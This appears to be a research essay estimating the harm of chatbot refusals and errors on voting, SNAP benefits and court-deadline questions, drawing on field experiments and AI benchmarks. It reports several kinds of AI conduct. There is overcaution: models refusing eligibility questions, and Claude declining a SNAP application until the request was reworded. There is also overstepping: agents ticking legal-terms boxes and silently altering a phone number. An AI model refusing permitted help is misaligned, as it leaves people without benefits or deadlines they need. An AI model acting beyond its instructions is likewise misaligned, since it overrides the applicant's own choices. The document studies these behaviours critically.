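Sometimes the missing fact is whether a person may vote at all. Someone who wrongly believes that a conviction bars her for life won't look up a deadline or a polling place, so this fact can matter more than all the others. In *Can Incarcerated Felons Be (Re)integrated into the Political System?*, Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2015) tested letters to people in Connecticut who had been in prison and could vote again, and found that the letters increased participation. The letters also encouraged people to take part and may have reassured some who already knew the rule, so the information may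 not account for the whole increase.

Studies of voter ID notices come closer to separating the effect of information from the effect of a reminder to vote. In *The Effects of Voter ID Notification on Voter Turnout* (2014), Citrin, Green and Levy sent letters to people in Virginia and Tennessee who seldom voted. Telling them about a new ID requirement raised turnout slightly. Letters that explained the requirement and offered help seemed to work somewhat better than letters that only said it existed. Because every letter mentioned the election, the difference between the versions is better evidence for the value of details and help than the overall gain.

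An evasive chatbot answer such as "identification rules vary, so check before you go" gives about as much information as the bare notice, while a full answer would list the accepted documents and explain how to get one. The difference in the experiment was small and uncertain, though, so it does not justify assuming that each missing detail keeps many people from voting.

*How Postregistration Laws Affect the Turnout of Citizens Registered to Vote* (Wolfinger, Highton and Mullin, 2005) found that registered people voted more often in states that mailed them sample ballots or the location of their polling place. The difference was largest for young people and those with less education, which suggests that these groups benefit most from receiving facts without having to search for them. The study compared states rather than assigning mailings at random, and states that send them may also make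 voting easier in other ways, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments provide.

Effects averaged over everyone who receives a letter can also understate the value of the information to those who lacked it. If a letter raises turnout by one percentage point among all recipients but only one in ten didn't already know its contents, the gain among that tenth could be ten points. It could also be much smaller if the letter worked mainly as a reminder. Separating the effect of the information from that of the reminder is important for chatbots because a user who asks about a deadline has already remembered the election and needs only the date.

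### Voters with false information

Evidence on how false voting information affects turnout comes from accidents and real attempts at deception, because researchers can't ethically send voters a wrong election date to see how many stay home.

Voters who miss the notice of a polling-place change still think the old address is correct. Tomkins and colleagues suggest that some of them go there on Election Day and never continue to the new site. A chatbot that gives the previous election's polling place would leave its user in the same position. The fall in turnout after a change therefore combines harm from missing information with harm from outdated information, and none of the studies can show how much comes from each.

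*Review of October 7 (and November 4) Elections* (McCormack, 2003) records that after the recall election, Los Angeles County supervisors asked the registrar to respond to a media report that 300,000 people couldn't find their polling places. Even if accurate, that count would include people who eventually found the right place, so it wouldn't show how many votes were lost.

During Canada's 2011 federal election, callers deliberately misled some voters by telling them their polling places had moved. *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?* (Kessler and Cornwall, 2012) compared turnout at individual polling stations with turnout at the previous election. In districts where people had reported misleading calls, turnout fell more at stations with many opponents of the governing Conservatives, the voters the callers allegedly targeted.

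This pattern fits the allegation, and comparing stations within a district rules out many other explanations, such as a dull local race that lowers turnout across the district. But Kessler and Cornwall didn't know which households had received calls, and nobody had assigned the calls at random. Opposition supporters in those districts may have had other reasons to stay home. People may also have been more likely to report calls where the contest was bitter, and a bitter contest can affect turnout differently on the two sides.

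The size of any effect is also hard to apply to a chatbot because turnout is measured across a whole polling station, while only some of its voters received and believed a call. If one voter in ten received a call and turnout fell by one percentage point, a tenth of the people called must have stayed home because of it. Checking an estimate this way requires the number of calls made, which the polling-station figures don't include.

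The callers also reached people who hadn't asked for anything and may already have known the right address. Someone who asks a chatbot wants an answer and doesn't already have one, so she may be more likely to believe an error. But callers who pose as election officials can choose the most damaging lie, while many chatbot errors are harmless or easy to correct. A voter sent to the wrong building can ask a poll worker where to go, but one who relies on a registration deadline that is too late, like those Claude gave in Michigan, may have no way to fix the mistake.

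Other research on election misinformation mostly concerns beliefs about things other than when and where to vote. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written articles and conversations with AI chatbots could protect people from false claims about elections. The first round took place just before the 2024 US election and included 5,432 registered voters. One of the study's main outcomes was belief in such claims. But someone can stop believing a rumor about fraud without becoming more likely to vote, and people who believe it may still know when and where to go.

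### Experiments with AI voter guides

A few experiments have tested whether a chatbot's answers affect voting. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot with access to California's official voter guide, for the state's November 2024 ballot measures. They randomly assigned California voters to answer questions about the measures using either BallotBot or an ordinary digital guide. *BallotBot*, the study's public registration, lists turnout among the planned outcomes.

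People who used BallotBot answered detailed questions better and were less overconfident. Those who knew little at the start also found it easier to get information. But BallotBot had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted.

The comparison group also had good information, so this null result doesn't show that voting information is useless. The design resembles the choice between answering and redirecting, because people in the comparison group went to an official source and used it, as a redirected user is meant to do. The result suggests that people who do this understand somewhat less than they would with a direct answer, but are probably not much less likely to vote.

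Outside an experiment, many people won't follow the link. The participants were also learning about ballot measures, and understanding a measure poorly doesn't stop someone from voting the way missing the registration deadline usually does. Ash and colleagues also used people's own reports of voting, which are less reliable than official records because some people claim to have voted when they didn't.

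A second experiment, with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, tested a chatbot based on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that those who used it rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased and had stronger intentions to vote. Intentions are a poor substitute for turnout here, because information barriers stop people who already intend to vote. A Swiss trial, also called *BallotBot*, planned to measure expected turnout, which has the same weakness.

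Sample size is a further problem. Suppose researchers divide 2,474 people equally between a chatbot and a comparison group, and about 60% of them vote. By a standard calculation, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in turnout of about 5.5 points. To have the same chance of detecting a one-point difference, which is closer to the effects of moving a polling place, the researchers would need about 75,000 people. Unless an experiment is very large, it could therefore find no clear effect even if the loss in turnout were big enough to matter across a state.

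The people who would gain most may also be missing from the results. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* notes that those who know least about politics are the least likely to use voter guides. It also cites surveys in which 10% to 15% of Americans used chatbots to learn about elections. If some of those chatbot users would never open an official guide, a chatbot's refusal could harm them more than the BallotBot experiment's comparison suggests.

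### From polling places to chatbot refusals

The Los Angeles estimate is a rough upper limit on how much a refusal lowers turnout for the average voter. If a chatbot's correct answer would have spared her the whole search for a new polling place, a refusal leaves her with that search, which lowered turnout in Los Angeles by about 1.2 points. But that drop occurred even though voters could consult a notice, phone the county or ask a neighbor. A refusal removes only one source, so its effect on the average voter should be smaller.

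The Los Angeles figure, however, is an average over everyone whose polling place changed, including those who read the new address on a notice and never had to search. People who ask a chatbot where to vote are more like the voters who had trouble finding the new site. If only 30 of every 100 voters had any trouble, and they account for the whole 1.2-point loss, their own turnout fell by four points.

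Asking also shows that a person is motivated. Many people who look up their polling place will vote whatever a chatbot replies, so a refusal does less harm. Someone who doesn't know that an election is coming won't ask, so a refusal can't harm the voters who would benefit most from a reminder. The same is true of the inattentive voters in Munich, who didn't know there was anything to look up.

Moving polling places can affect even motivated voters, though. In *Driving Saints to Sin*, McNulty, Dowling and Ariotti (2009) studied a school budget vote in New York State, the kind of local contest that mostly attracts committed voters. Moving the polling places reduced in-person voting by more than the two percentage points typical of such studies, according to Meredith.

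People who have already reached the polls are even more committed, but some of them also give up. Meredith cites a count of 11,858 people at 30 polling places in California's 2008 presidential primary, in which about 1.9% left without voting. In a larger count in 2016, at least 1.8% did so. Long lines made leaving more likely. Waiting in line takes more time than searching again, so these figures can't be used to estimate the effect of a refusal.

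The harm from a refusal also depends on what the person asked and when. Most of the evidence about missing information concerns polling places, which voters can usually look up until the polls close. On October 19, 2026, the last day to register in Pennsylvania, a person who asks how to register has only a few hours to find the answer elsewhere. The polling-place studies from Los Angeles and the six states don't cover this situation, because everyone in them had already registered.

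## Benefits questions: take-up experiments and tests of AI help

The harm from a refusal is easiest to quantify for benefits questions, because a missed benefit, unlike a lost vote, has a dollar value. Researchers have randomly assigned some people to receive information about a benefit or hands-on help claiming it, then checked government records to see who enrolled.

Many people who are eligible for benefits never claim them. In 2012, SNAP reached 83% of eligible people but only 42% of eligible elderly people (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019, *Take-Up and Targeting*). About one in five eligible households does not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers through the tax system.

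Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study how citizens deal with government, sort the obstacles to claiming benefits into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs come from forms, documents and interviews. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and distrust of government. Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues (2022), in *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*, point out that an offer of free money can look like a scam.

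A chatbot that explains how to apply makes the process easier to learn, but it does little to reduce the work of applying unless it also helps with the form. In a survey from the late 1990s, the average SNAP application took about five hours and two trips, though states have since made applying easier. So a refusal does the most harm to someone who needs only a fact, and may do little harm to someone who already has the facts but can't face the paperwork.

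### Trials of information and hands-on help

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo studied 31,888 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over who had Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, but not SNAP. Most of them probably qualified for SNAP too. A third got no mailing. Another third got a letter saying that they probably qualified and giving the state agency's phone number. Most of this second group also got a reminder postcard if they didn't call. The last third got nearly the same mailing, but with the phone number of Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit whose staff filled in the application over the phone and helped with the documents.

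Within nine months, 5.8% of the people who got no mail had enrolled, compared with 10.5% of those who were mailed information and 17.6% of those who were also offered help. About 30% of each mailed group called, so the offer of help didn't attract more callers, but it raised the share of callers who enrolled. That share was 22.6% among callers who reached the state agency and 45.0% among those who reached the nonprofit.

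The state approved about three-quarters of applications in every group, so the help worked mainly by getting more people to apply rather than by making their applications more successful. It cost about $60 for each additional enrollee, compared with $20 for information alone. The difference was mostly staff time, which an AI system might reduce.

Information had a larger effect on claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit in a trial reported in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (Bhargava and Manoli, 2015). Bhargava and Manoli worked with the US tax agency, the IRS, to write again to 35,050 tax filers who had ignored a first notice and left $26 million unclaimed. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo put the average increase in claims at 22 percentage points.

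*Why are Benefits Left on the Table?*, an earlier version of the paper by Bhargava and Manoli, reports that 14% of people responded to the mailing. Simplifying it added nine percentage points, and showing the size of the benefit added another eight. So a correct answer that is hard to follow can fail to prompt people who would have acted on a plain one. According to Bhargava and Manoli's 2016 registration of the trial, letters designed to ease worries about stigma, the application or audits did not raise the response.

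Linos and colleagues tested similar messages in six California trials in 2018 and 2019, with about a million observations. The letters and texts told low-income households about the federal and state credits. They varied in sender, format and amount of detail, and some gave the address and hours of a free tax-preparation site. No version clearly raised the share of households that filed a return or claimed a credit, and the larger trials could rule out a gain of even half a percentage point.

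The most likely explanation is the size of the task. The people in Bhargava and Manoli's study had already filed a tax return and only had to complete a short extra form. Many of the Californians were not legally required to file, so they would have had to start a return from scratch. Linos and colleagues add that the Pennsylvanians in the SNAP trial were also in contact with government already, through Medicaid.

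These null results are weaker evidence about chatbots than they first seem, because hardly anyone in the trials had asked a question. As with the letters to voters, the few people who wanted the information may have gained more than the average for everyone contacted. In one trial, only about 10% of the people who got a text clicked its link.

The result is more discouraging for redirects. Giving people the address of a free tax-preparation site made no detectable difference, probably because they still had to gather documents and go there at set hours. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, the person who answered the phone started filling out the form.

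In a student aid trial of low-income families with a child finishing high school, Bettinger and colleagues (2012) found the same contrast between giving information and giving help. According to Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's summary, information about aid and nearby colleges had no detectable effect alone, but information combined with help on a streamlined application raised college enrollment by eight percentage points, or about a quarter.

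| Trial | People | Gain from information alone | Gain from information with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, SNAP | Older people already on Medicaid | 4.7 points | 11.8 points |
| Bhargava and Manoli, EITC | Tax filers who had ignored one notice | About 22 points | Not tested |
| Linos and colleagues, EITC | Low-income Californians, many of whom didn't file taxes | None detected | None detected from referrals to help |
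| Bettinger and colleagues, student aid | Low-income high school seniors | None detected | 8 points in college enrollment |

Newer work hasn't settled whether outreach messages increase take-up. In *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up*, Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues (2025) report four more outreach experiments with 542,804 people and describe the evidence as often mixed.

### Dollars lost per 1,000 refusals

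The SNAP trial allows a rough estimate of how many enrollments are lost when a chatbot turns away 1,000 people who qualify for SNAP, don't receive it and ask how to get it. The trial's callers are the best stand-in for these people, since they were interested enough to call. People who got mail but didn't call enrolled at about the same rate as people who got no mail, so the callers account for nearly the whole gain. Enrollment rose 4.7 points across everyone who got mail, and 28.9% of them called, so the gain among callers was about 16 points, or 163 enrollments per 1,000 people who ask.

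Hands-on help added a further 22 points among callers (45.0% minus 22.6%), or 224 enrollments per 1,000.

Enrollees in the information group received an average of $115 a month. More than half of them would have enrolled anyway, and people who enrolled without any mailing received an average of $146. Excluding those who would have enrolled anyway leaves an average of about $78 a month, or $940 a year, for those who enrolled because of the mailing.

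A refused user loses this money only if she doesn't get the same information or help elsewhere. The table uses the invented shares from the decision model (3%, 15% and 30%) and the extreme case in which nobody finds a substitute.

| What the refusal withholds | 3% find no substitute | 15% find none | 30% find none | Nobody finds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information on qualifying and applying | $4,600 | $23,000 | $46,000 | $153,000 |
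| Hands-on help with the application | $6,300 | $32,000 | $63,000 | $211,000 |

When an assistant refuses to give information, the loss is about $5,000 to $150,000 a year per 1,000 eligible people who ask. The range is wide mostly because we don't know how many of them find another source.

The estimate assumes that a chatbot's answer would be correct and work as well as an official letter followed by a call to the state agency. The second row requires the much stronger assumption that a chatbot could match trained staff who spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with each caller who went on to apply.

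It also assumes that people who are refused an answer would behave like people who got no letter. That probably makes the loss too large, because someone who asks about SNAP already has it in mind and may try again next month. The results for the reminder postcard are somewhat reassuring. The postcard raised enrollment from 9.2% to 11.2%, almost entirely by producing more calls. About 23% of callers enrolled with or without it, so the figure per caller doesn't depend much on the reminder.

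Other assumptions make the estimated loss too small. Some of the callers did not qualify, which lowers the gain per caller. The table counts one year of benefits, but older Pennsylvanians usually enroll for three years, and about 90% of the trial's effect remained after 23 months. The dollar amounts date from 2016 and come from older people, mostly living alone. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) puts SNAP spending in fiscal 2025 at roughly $95 billion for over 37 million families. That is about $2,570 per family, nearly three times the figure used here.

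A dollar of SNAP may also be worth less than a dollar to the recipient. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Rafkin use a historical change that made food stamps free to estimate that recipients valued each dollar at 59 cents on average, with bounds of 42 and 77 cents. At 59 cents, the $153,000 falls to about $90,000. This is a loss to households, not to the country as a whole, because taxpayers keep what households don't claim.

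### How models answer questions about eligibility

Propel, whose app lets people check their SNAP balance, has tested whether models refuse questions about the program. In one pair of questions from Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, a woman lost her job two months ago, has had no income since, and has $10,000 in the bank. She asks whether she can get food stamps, and the model may reply only YES, NO or REFUSE. The right answer is NO if she lives in Texas, which limits savings, and YES if she lives in California, which has no savings limit for most applicants.

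OpenAI's o1 refused the Texas question, while two of the company's smaller models answered it correctly. On the California question, every OpenAI model either refused or answered wrongly, and all the Anthropic and Google models passed. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but the reason for refusing is still relevant. Eligibility depends on facts the user hasn't given, and under federal rules only agency staff can decide it. A model designed only for strict accuracy could therefore refuse almost every such question.

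Propel's scoring counts every failure equally, but a wrong YES and a wrong NO do different amounts of harm. If a chatbot wrongly answers YES to the Texan, she spends some hours on an application that the state rejects. If it wrongly answers NO to the Californian, she may never apply and so may lose months of food assistance. A chatbot should therefore have stronger evidence before telling someone she doesn't qualify than before encouraging her to apply. The first part of Propel's series names the wrong NO as a specific harm to watch for, and lists "contact your eligibility worker" as a safe reply when a model can't answer.

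A vague answer can discourage people just as effectively. In August and September 2025, Propel asked 44 models the question about $10,000 without naming a state (*AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*). GPT-3.5 replied that the savings "may make you ineligible" because the program has asset limits. That is true, but only 13 states apply such limits to most applicants, so most people who gave up because of this answer would have been wrong to do so. Newer models such as GPT-5 answered that it depends on the state and listed the 13. Some added that Nebraska's limit is $25,000, so $10,000 wouldn't disqualify anyone there.

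Some AI products can now operate a web browser for the user. In a small 2026 test, *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*, Propel asked ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Cowork to work through the online SNAP applications in California and Florida. Propel submitted no applications and calls the test exploratory. ChatGPT started at once when asked to "Apply for food stamps for me". Claude declined that request but agreed once the testers reworded it as help with filling out the form.

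Claude had a sensible reason to refuse, because an application is a legal statement that the applicant should make herself. But someone who doesn't think to reword the request also loses the help. Both agents still ticked the box confirming that the applicant had read the legal terms, which was the step that most needed caution. They also guessed at answers that could affect eligibility. The testers had supplied a phone number with too many digits, and Claude noticed the mistake but shortened the number without asking. Neither agent finished within an hour without someone stepping in. An agent that asked about the phone number and left the legal box to the user would have been safer and more helpful than one that refused at the start.

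### Public Benefits Bench

Vals AI, a company that tests models, built a much larger set of 459 SNAP scenarios covering every state, Guam and the Virgin Islands. For each scenario, policy experts checked a list of points, usually six or seven, that a good answer should contain. A model's score is the share of those points it covers. A second model plays the client and a third grades the conversation. The grader agreed with the experts on about 81% of the points they both marked.

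In June 2026, Vals AI reported how 12 models did with and without web search, and with and without a conversation in which they could ask the client questions. The averages were:

| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation added about 24.5 points and web search about 4.5. Vals AI compares the gain from conversation to a caseworker's interview, where good questions bring out the details that decide a case. This is plausible, but the test's design may explain part of the gain. In the sample conversation that Vals AI published, the simulated client's instructions included the points a good answer should mention, such as the exact time limit and the notice period, and the client asked about several of them. A real applicant might not know to ask, like the voters who had never heard of Utah's ID rule.

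By October 12, 2026, the best score had risen from 68% to 77%, achieved by Claude Opus 5. Newer models didn't always do better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 57%, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 61%.

Omissions lower the score, as they do in CarryOnBench, so a score of 77% doesn't mean that 23% of what the model wrote was wrong. The sample question is about how long unspent benefits stay on a Missouri client's card after her case closes. One of the expected points was a warning that large balances attract thieves, and leaving it out wouldn't mislead anyone about the deadline.

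The model's reply to that question is also an example of partial abstention. Federal rules let states count nine months either from the last use of the card or from each deposit, and the model couldn't find out which rule Missouri follows. The reply disclosed this and gave the number to call. It also advised the client to spend each deposit within nine months, which is safe under both rules. A refusal would have withheld that advice too.

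Vals AI concludes that general-purpose AI is not yet a reliable source on SNAP and advises states to steer residents toward trusted sources. In the longer term, it recommends that agencies publish more of their procedures and build chatbots that work from agency manuals. The models did worst on local office practice and some recent changes in the law, and agencies have information on both that chatbots lack.

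The value of the short-term advice depends on whether people can reach the trusted source. Vals AI itself notes that waits on state phone lines routinely exceed an hour. In Pennsylvania, the mailing that gave the state's number in effect redirected people to a trusted source, and those who called it enrolled half as often as callers who reached someone with time to help. The benchmark also has no human comparison, so it can't show whether human help is any better than a chatbot that scores 77%.

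### The caseworker trial

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, measured how people perform with and without a chatbot. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help clients apply for benefits and had about four years' experience on average. Between May and July 2025, each one took a test of 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California. The questions were hard because their topics came from mistakes that government auditors had found in real cases.

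A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The suggestions were real model outputs, but the researchers set how many were wrong, so each caseworker's chatbot was right between 53% and 100% of the time. The researchers asked everyone not to use Google or other tools.

Unaided caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly, compared with 20% to 25% from guessing. Suggestions that were 53% to 73% accurate raised caseworkers' accuracy by 8 points, those that were 80% to 93% accurate raised it by 24 points, and those that were 96% to 100% accurate raised it by 27 points.

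Caseworkers gained little from the last improvements in the chatbot's accuracy because they often ignored good advice. They scored 65% on hard questions even when every suggestion was correct. They also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and how accurate it was, 0.04, was practically zero. They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, whatever its quality.

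Wrong suggestions greatly reduced caseworkers' accuracy on the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of suggestions that must be right for the help to raise accuracy.

| Questions | Unaided | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Share that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
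| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

On easy questions, wrong suggestions lowered these caseworkers' accuracy far more than correct ones raised it, because most would have been right without help. On hard questions, their accuracy was already low, so wrong suggestions could not lower it much. The 81% figure is rough because it comes from four questions, but the pattern goes against the common instinct to let a chatbot answer easy questions and refuse hard ones. A mediocre chatbot mostly adds errors when people already know the answer, and withholding it does the most harm on questions they would otherwise get wrong.

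A real chatbot that the company Nava built for these caseworkers answered 85% of the test's multiple-choice questions correctly. It got 76% right on a subset that the researchers also asked as open-ended questions. Both scores are well above the 36% overall accuracy required in the table.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as eligibility, and should check and cite their sources instead. That makes sense if caseworkers do check, but the trial suggests that those who answer from memory will be wrong about half the time on questions as hard as these.

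The trial's main weakness as evidence about refusals is that caseworkers in the control group couldn't look anything up, whereas someone whose chatbot refuses can search the web, open the policy manual or ask a colleague. Caseworkers refused by a chatbot would therefore probably score higher than the control group's 49%, and imperfect suggestions would improve on that score by less. The researchers also picked the clearest correct suggestions, and nobody had to work out how to phrase a question. The test measured accuracy, not whether any client got or lost benefits.

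### Applicants without training

The researchers chose caseworkers partly because a trained professional can catch a bad answer before it reaches a client. Their results only weakly support this reasoning, since wrong suggestions misled many caseworkers even on easy questions. Applicants presumably know less, so fewer of them could catch the errors. But judging by the table, they also have less accuracy to lose from a wrong answer and more to gain from a correct one.

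The balance could still be worse for applicants. A caseworker who hears that a client doesn't qualify may have seen a similar client succeed, while an applicant who hears the same may just give up. She may also leave out the fact the answer depends on, and she has no list of four or five possible answers to choose from. An applicant might trust the chatbot more than the caseworkers did, which would increase both the benefit of right answers and the damage from wrong ones. We can't tell from the trial which of these effects is larger.

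A little direct evidence comes from people who receive SNAP. Each month about 200,000 of Propel's 5 million users miss an expected deposit, most often because of a paperwork problem during renewal. Often they only need to do something small, such as send in a late report. People who reapply instead restart a 30-day clock and can wait up to a month longer for their money. If a chatbot only tells people to contact the agency, they have to find this out themselves.

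Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes two remedies that Propel tried in 2025. The first was a fixed series of questions for about 1,300 Californians. An AI system wrote the code for it, and staff edited the result. The second was an AI chat assistant that worked from a detailed help guide and served about 1,000 people across the country. Of those offered the chat, 53% used it. In both randomized tests, users got their benefits back somewhat sooner than the control group, and more of them did so within the same month.

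Guarino calls the improvements modest and gives no figures, and Propel was evaluating its own product. Staff also watched the conversations and took over when the assistant couldn't help, a backup that general chatbots don't offer. Still, the users had no training in benefits rules, and the outcome was money on their cards rather than a test score.

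## Court and legal-procedure questions

A missed court deadline is harder to undo than a missed SNAP renewal, after which a household can apply again and wait for its money. If the California tenant doesn't file a written answer within ten court days, her landlord can ask for a default judgment, a ruling for one side because the other never responded. She can lose her home before any judge hears her defense, and to reopen the case she would have to persuade the court that she had a good reason for missing the deadline. In a debt case, a default judgment can let the creditor take part of a person's wages. If someone misses a court date for a minor offense, the court can issue a warrant for her arrest.

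Many people face these deadlines without a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reports in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. The Pew Charitable Trusts found in *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) that, where data were available, more than 70% of debt lawsuits over about a decade ended in a default judgment.

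Better information wouldn't prevent all of those defaults. Some people never receive the papers, and others know they owe the money and see no point in answering. But a person who answers can make the collector prove that the debt is hers and the amount is right, and anyone who stayed silent only because she didn't know how to respond lost that chance.

### Information, advice and practicing law without a license

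American states allow only licensed lawyers to practice law. In New York, anyone else who furnishes counsel, provides legal services or poses as an attorney breaks Section 478 of the Judiciary Law, as the lawyer Oliver Roberts explains in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). The offense has no precise definition. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, says in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) that practicing law often just means doing what lawyers do, and that the definition varies by state.

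Court clerks and self-help centers give legal information, meaning the rules, forms and deadlines that apply to everyone in the same position. They don't give legal advice, which is a recommendation about what a particular person should do in their circumstances.

A tenant facing eviction can ask for information or for advice. She is asking for information if she writes, "How long does a tenant in California have to answer an eviction summons?" The answer is ten court days if someone handed her the papers. She might instead write, "I'm two months behind and my landlord never fixed the heater. Should I fight this or move out?" That is a request for advice, because a good answer depends on her lease, her evidence and her chances in court.

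Many real questions fall between the two. If she says she was handed the papers on Tuesday, December 1, 2026, and asks for her last day to respond, the answer is December 15. That applies a rule to her case, but it mostly requires counting days and takes little legal judgment. Even the question about fighting or moving out has a procedural part. A chatbot could decline to predict who would win and still tell her the deadline, what happens if she ignores it, and where to find free legal help. Refusing the whole question because part of it calls for advice is overcautious, since it also withholds the deadline.

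The few precedents that Bloomberg Government describes leave some room for this kind of reply. In 1967 a non-lawyer was convicted over a best-selling book of estate-planning advice, but the conviction was overturned after a First Amendment challenge. In 2014 South Carolina's Supreme Court found that LegalZoom, a website that fills in legal forms from customers' answers, wasn't practicing law. Stating a published deadline involves less judgment than giving estate-planning advice or filling in legal forms. But neither case concerned a chatbot, and one state's ruling doesn't bind courts in another.

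### Redesigned summonses, reminders and self-help

Several experiments show that the way people receive procedural facts affects court outcomes. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, studied New York City's summonses for low-level offenses. About two in five people who got one missed their court date, and the court then issued a warrant. A redesigned form moved the date and court location to the top and made the threat of a warrant easier to see. It reduced failures to appear by 13%. In a randomized trial, text-message reminders reduced them by 21%, or roughly eight percentage points if two in five people would otherwise have missed court. The two changes together led to 30,000 fewer warrants over three years.

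Neither result measures the effect of giving people a fact they lacked, because everyone in the study already had the date on paper. The new form made the date easier to notice, and the texts reminded people who might have forgotten it. As with the letters to voters, someone who asks a question doesn't need a reminder, so the 21% probably overstates the harm of a refusal. The new form's effect is a better guide to the harm of evasive answers. The New York results suggest that some readers will miss a deadline placed under four paragraphs of disclaimers.

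In *The Problem of Default* (2015), Greiner and Matthews came closer to studying people who don't know how to respond to a lawsuit. They sent letters to randomly chosen defendants in Boston debt-collection cases, urging them to take part. Those who got letters were more likely to do so, although most still didn't. Because the letters combined practical information, encouragement and a reminder, the trial can't show how much each contributed, but it does show that a plain letter can provide something a summons lacks.

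Help with procedure may get a tenant into court without being enough to win. In a Massachusetts trial, *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013), tenants facing eviction received limited help, such as instruction and assistance with forms, and a randomly chosen group was also offered a lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the rest. Measuring the harm of a refusal would also require a group that got no help. The trial had no such group, so we can't tell how many of that one-third would have lost their homes without the limited help.

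### Who takes legal problems to a chatbot

JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports the best survey of chatbot use for legal disputes. JUSTICE, a legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Use was highest among 18- to 24-year-olds, at 26%, and was 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

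Seventy-seven of the users shared their conversations, which covered faulty goods, deposits, evictions, dismissal and debt. Many asked the chatbot to draft or improve a complaint. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reports that one user asked for a phone script because a bailiff had been in touch about council tax, and another wrote "Can you talk me through what happens in court I'm scared about the process". That last request is only about procedure, and simply being told to see a solicitor would not have eased the person's fear.

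Only 6% of the chatbot users, about 14 people, relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources, compared with 1.9 for people who didn't use a chatbot. Even if the 3.7 includes the chatbot, its users still drew on more sources besides it than non-users did in total. This lowers the likely harm of a refusal, since most chatbot users would have had somewhere else to look.

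The share of people who would find nothing after a refusal may be higher than 6%, though. People who consult a government website may not find the answer there, and some may have gone to the chatbot because the website had already confused them. The survey also recruited participants online, so it probably missed many of the people with the fewest alternatives. And someone facing a ten-day deadline, which is rare in a refund dispute, has much less time to try a second source.

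Chatbot users were less likely than others to have asked a solicitor for advice (33.9% against 44.6%), but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice (a charity that gives free advice) or a legal helpline. The survey can't show whether the chatbot replaced a solicitor or these people couldn't afford one to begin with.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

US federal court data provide some evidence of how people use legal help from AI, but only when cases are filed. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving people who represented themselves had been about 11% for years, but was 16.8% in fiscal 2025. According to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, people without lawyers filed about 23,000 new suits a year between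 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in 2025.

AI probably explains part of the rise. The increase came mostly in types of case that mainly require a well-organized account of what happened, such as civil rights complaints and consumer credit disputes. It was essentially absent from patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged almost none from before ChatGPT, 1% from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. But everyone got access to these tools at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without AI. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase.

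The new cases don't seem to have done better than the old ones. Shah and Levy found little sign that the quality of self-represented cases had changed. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analyzed about 2.8 million filings from a federal database that Shah and Levy also used, and looked more closely at complaints whose style suggested AI drafting. These complaints contained more legal citations than other self-written complaints, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the people who filed them won no more often.

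That gap could exist even if AI improved every complaint, because AI may also have drawn in weaker ones. The AI-style complaints came disproportionately from people who appeared in the data for the first time, and these newcomers may have brought claims that no lawyer would take. Self-represented plaintiffs also fared poorly before ChatGPT, losing 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

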